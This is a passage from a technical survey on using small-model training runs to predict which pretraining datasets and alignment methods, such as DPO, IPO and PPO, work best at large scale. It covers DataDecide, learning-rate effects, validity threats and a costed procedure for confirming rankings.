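The large studies of model size come from pretraining and rank datasets, not alignment methods. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each. Training the 1,050 models took about 820,000 GPU-hours. Because the team had results for every dataset at 1B, they could check whether a dataset that lost the small comparison did better at that size. Developers normally can't check this, because they train a large model only on the dataset that won.

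DataDecide measured how often a small model correctly predicts which of two datasets is better for training a model with 1 billion parameters. With 25 datasets there are 300 pairs, and the ranking at 150 million parameters was right for about 80% of them, compared with 50% for guessing. Training tokens grew in proportion to model size, so compute grew with the square of size, and a 150M run needed roughly 2% of the compute of a 1B run. That is good accuracy for so little compute, although about 60 pairs were still in the wrong order.

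A curve fitted over several sizes can in principle predict that one dataset will overtake another, which a ranking at a single size can't do. The team tried eight ways of fitting such curves, but none led to better decisions than ranking at a single size with the same compute. The datasets' curves often crossed, but real crossings were hard to tell from noise.

How well small models predicted the ranking of datasets at 1B depended heavily on the benchmark. Very small models were enough for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but the ranking on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, was barely predictable even from runs nearly as large as the full 1B run. A benchmark allows better predictions when scores differ much more between datasets than between random seeds. At 1B, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 points for some datasets.

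Small models predicted large-scale rankings better when they were scored on the probability they gave to the correct answer instead of on how many answers they got right. On two programming benchmarks, this raised decision accuracy from about chance to 80%, because models that solve no problems can still differ in the probability they give to correct solutions. It didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks, one of them GSM8K, the usual small-scale test for alignment methods. Pretrained-only models of 1B parameters or less are very weak at mathematics, so GSM8K may work better for models that have had post-training.

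This probability measure is risky for comparing alignment methods, because even the best models in the DeepMind experiments became less likely to give the dataset's preferred responses.

### Lower learning rates for the small models

Magnusson and colleagues chose their training settings by a rule based on model size and used the same settings for every dataset. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this is the wrong comparison, because a developer will tune the large model for whichever dataset wins. In one of their tests, using a 125-million-parameter model throughout, a popular web dataset beat a version with stricter removal of repetitive text at one learning rate and lost to it at a slightly higher one.

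The study compared 23 datasets. For the larger models, with 774 million and 1 billion parameters, training settings were tuned separately for each dataset over a grid of six learning rates, four batch sizes and three values of weight decay (which shrinks the weights slightly at each step). The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

At standard learning rates ($3 \times 10^{-4}$ for two of the small models and $10^{-3}$ for the third), the three small models' rankings correlated below 0.75 with the ranking from the tuned 774M model. When the team cut the small models' learning rates below $10^{-4}$, all three correlations rose above 0.92. The team recommends using rates 10 to 100 times lower than the standard ones.

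To see why this helps, consider one training step with learning rate $\eta$. The validation loss falls by approximately

$$\eta\, a - \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, b$$

where $a$ measures how well the dataset's gradient lines up with the gradient of the validation loss, and $b$ measures how sharply the loss curves in the direction of the step. Suppose dataset 1 has $a = 1$ and $b = 12$, and dataset 2 has $a = 0.8$ and $b = 4$. (These values are invented.)

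| Learning rate | Fall in loss, dataset 1 | Fall in loss, dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0094 | 0.0078 |
| 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.060 |

At the low learning rate, the curvature term has little effect, and dataset 1 ranks higher because its examples are more like the validation text. At the high rate, dataset 2 ranks higher because its steps overshoot less. A developer can fix overshooting by tuning the large run, so the ranking at the low rate is more useful.

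Measurements support this explanation. The team summed the alignment term over the first 2,000 steps of training. At low learning rates, the dataset rankings by this sum were almost identical for the 125M and 774M models, with a correlation above 0.98. At high rates, the small model's sum still had a correlation of about 0.88 with the tuned large model's ranking, while the correlation for the small model's actual loss fell below 0.4. The team also proved a version of the result for random feature models, which are simple networks in which only the last layer learns.

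The lower rate requires no extra compute and can save some. At that rate, a 70M model's ranking of the datasets after 27% of training already correlated above 0.95 with the final ranking from the tuned 774M model. Models trained this way perform poorly because they have learned so little, but they are used only to rank the datasets.

### Why low learning rates may not help with preference training

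This reasoning assumes that every run uses the same loss and only the data change. Alignment methods differ in their losses, and at a very low learning rate some of those differences disappear. Let $g = h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)$ be the gap that DPO and IPO both try to widen. For one pair, the gradients are

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta g)\,\nabla g, \qquad \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = -\beta\,(1 - 2\beta g)\,\nabla g$$

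Training starts at $g = 0$, where the DPO and IPO gradients are $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\nabla g$ and $-\beta \nabla g$. These point in the same direction, and the Adam optimizer largely cancels the factor of 2, so the methods behave differently only once $g$ has grown. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $g = 5$, the coefficient on $\nabla g$ is still 76% of its initial value for DPO but zero for IPO. If the learning rate is so low that $g$ stays near zero, DPO and IPO will tie regardless of which does better in a full run.

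The same problem affects reinforcement learning. PPO and CISPO treat a token differently only when its probability ratio reaches a clipping limit, and with tiny updates the ratio stays close to 1. Low learning rates would also keep a model from over-optimizing, and AlpacaFarm ranked PPO and best-of-1024 correctly only when over-optimization occurred.

Lower learning rates could plausibly help researchers rank preference datasets under a single loss, which is closer to what Wang and colleagues did. But they used each training example only once, while preference training often makes several passes, and that difference could still matter. So could their choice to rank datasets mainly by validation loss, which predicted benchmark results poorly in the DPO experiments on Qwen3 models.

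Their other recommendation, to judge each option at its own best settings, applies directly to alignment methods. PPO overtook DPO on programming problems after tuning, which is a good reason to follow it.

### What small models can't establish alone

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, explain why even a perfect experiment on small models leaves a gap. They treat a change to a training recipe as a medical researcher treats a drug. Its effect is

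$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[\,y(a) \mid \psi\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,y(\emptyset) \mid \psi\,]$$

where $\psi$ is the training recipe, including the model size, $a$ is the change, $y$ is the score, and $\emptyset$ means no change. If the change is to use method A instead of method B, this is the same quantity as the difference $\Delta(c)$ that defines a rank reversal.

An experiment has internal validity if the change caused the measured difference. Small models are good for this because a researcher can vary one thing at a time and repeat the runs. The experiment has external validity if the effect also holds for the recipe the researcher cares about, which means $\tau(a,y;\psi) = \tau(a,y;\psi')$ for a small recipe $\psi'$ and a large one $\psi$. Choosing between two methods requires only that the sign of the effect match.

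An effect that changes with size can also be predictable if it changes by a known rule. But König and colleagues point out that small runs can't confirm that the rule holds at a larger size. Suppose A leads B by 6 points at 1B, 4 at 2B and 2 at 4B. Two patterns fit these results exactly. The lead may keep falling by 2 points with every doubling, so that B wins above 8B, or it may level off at 2 points, so that A always wins. A run at 16B would show which pattern is right, while more seeds at the smaller sizes would only make the three numbers more precise.

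They also separate external validity from construct validity, which is whether a substitute for the change or the score measures the same thing as the original. AlpacaFarm replaced human labels and human judges, so it tested construct validity, while DataDecide tested external validity across sizes. Cheap testbeds for alignment methods often make both kinds of substitution, and those that do need both tests.

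König and colleagues accept that theory and a record of past successes can also support a prediction. Otherwise, the argument would rule out relying on any small experiment, since a check at 16B doesn't show what happens at 70B. Pretraining loss has such a record. They cite DeepSeek's developers, who accurately predicted the performance of a 67B model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. Alignment methods have a much more limited record, so a confirming run is more valuable for them.

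### A procedure for checking a ranking

None of these works sets out a procedure for alignment methods, but together they suggest one.

A check should include at least three model sizes below the target, with the largest about ten times the smallest. Rankings at two neighboring sizes can agree by luck, or because the order changes only at larger sizes, as it did for DPO settings above 1.7B. If one method's lead shrinks steadily as models grow, the order at the target size is still uncertain, even if that method wins at every size tested.

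Each method needs separate tuning at every size, especially of its learning rate. In the pretraining study, the small models' rankings stayed above 0.90 across different batch sizes and weight decays, provided the learning rate was low. Preference training also requires tuning $\beta$. At the target size, partial runs can replace most of the full tuning runs.

**Seeds.** It helps to rerun each method's best settings with new seeds and leave the original tuning run out of the average, since the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the gap to be detected. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point gap takes about 6 seeds per method, and a 2-point gap takes about 17. Magnusson and colleagues saved compute by stopping the second and third seeds of their smaller models after a quarter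 of the target compute budget.

Researchers should use several benchmarks, including at least one that needs no judge. Before comparing methods on a benchmark, they should check that scores differ more between methods than between seeds, and drop the benchmark at that size if they don't. Judging costs little compared with training. At the 2023 prices in AlpacaFarm, scoring one model on 805 instructions cost about $10 with simulated judges and $242 with people. A small human comparison of the final candidates is therefore affordable, and it can expose a judge that favors one method's style.

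To confirm a small-scale ranking, researchers can write down the predicted order and then train the top two methods at the target size. Training only the predicted winner would show that it works, but not whether the other method would have done better.

One run of each method can be enough if the gap is large. Suppose the predicted order has an 80% chance of being right, the figure for dataset pairs in DataDecide, and runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the true gap is 4 points, the chance that the prediction is right rises to 98% when the confirming runs agree with it and falls to 26% when they disagree. If the true gap is 1 point, the chance is 88% when they agree and 69% when they disagree, so the prediction is still more likely than not to be right either way. With a gap that small, a developer may as well choose the method that takes less compute.

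To estimate the cost, suppose a developer has eight offline methods and a 70B target. All runs use the same data, so compute is roughly proportional to model size. The developer tries nine settings per method and uses five new seeds, keeping four methods after 3B and two after 10B:

| Step | Training runs | Cost in full 70B runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tune eight methods at 1B and 3B | 144 | 4.1 |
| Repeat their best settings with new seeds | 80 | 2.3 |
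| Tune four methods at 10B | 36 | 5.1 |
| Repeat their best settings with new seeds | 20 | 2.9 |
| Tune two methods at 70B, stopping at 30% | 18 | 5.4 |
| Finish the best run of each | 2 | 1.4 |
| Total | | 21.2 |

Tuning all eight methods at 70B with full runs would take 72 units of compute. Using partial runs for all eight and finishing the best run of each would take 27.2, not much more than the whole procedure. With only two methods to compare, the developer could skip the small models and go straight to the 70B steps, which would take 6.8. Small testbeds therefore save the most compute when there are many candidates and most are clearly worse, or when the developer lacks the compute for several runs at the target size.

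Online methods would cost more, though fitting a curve to the early part of each run can reduce the cost if training stays stable.
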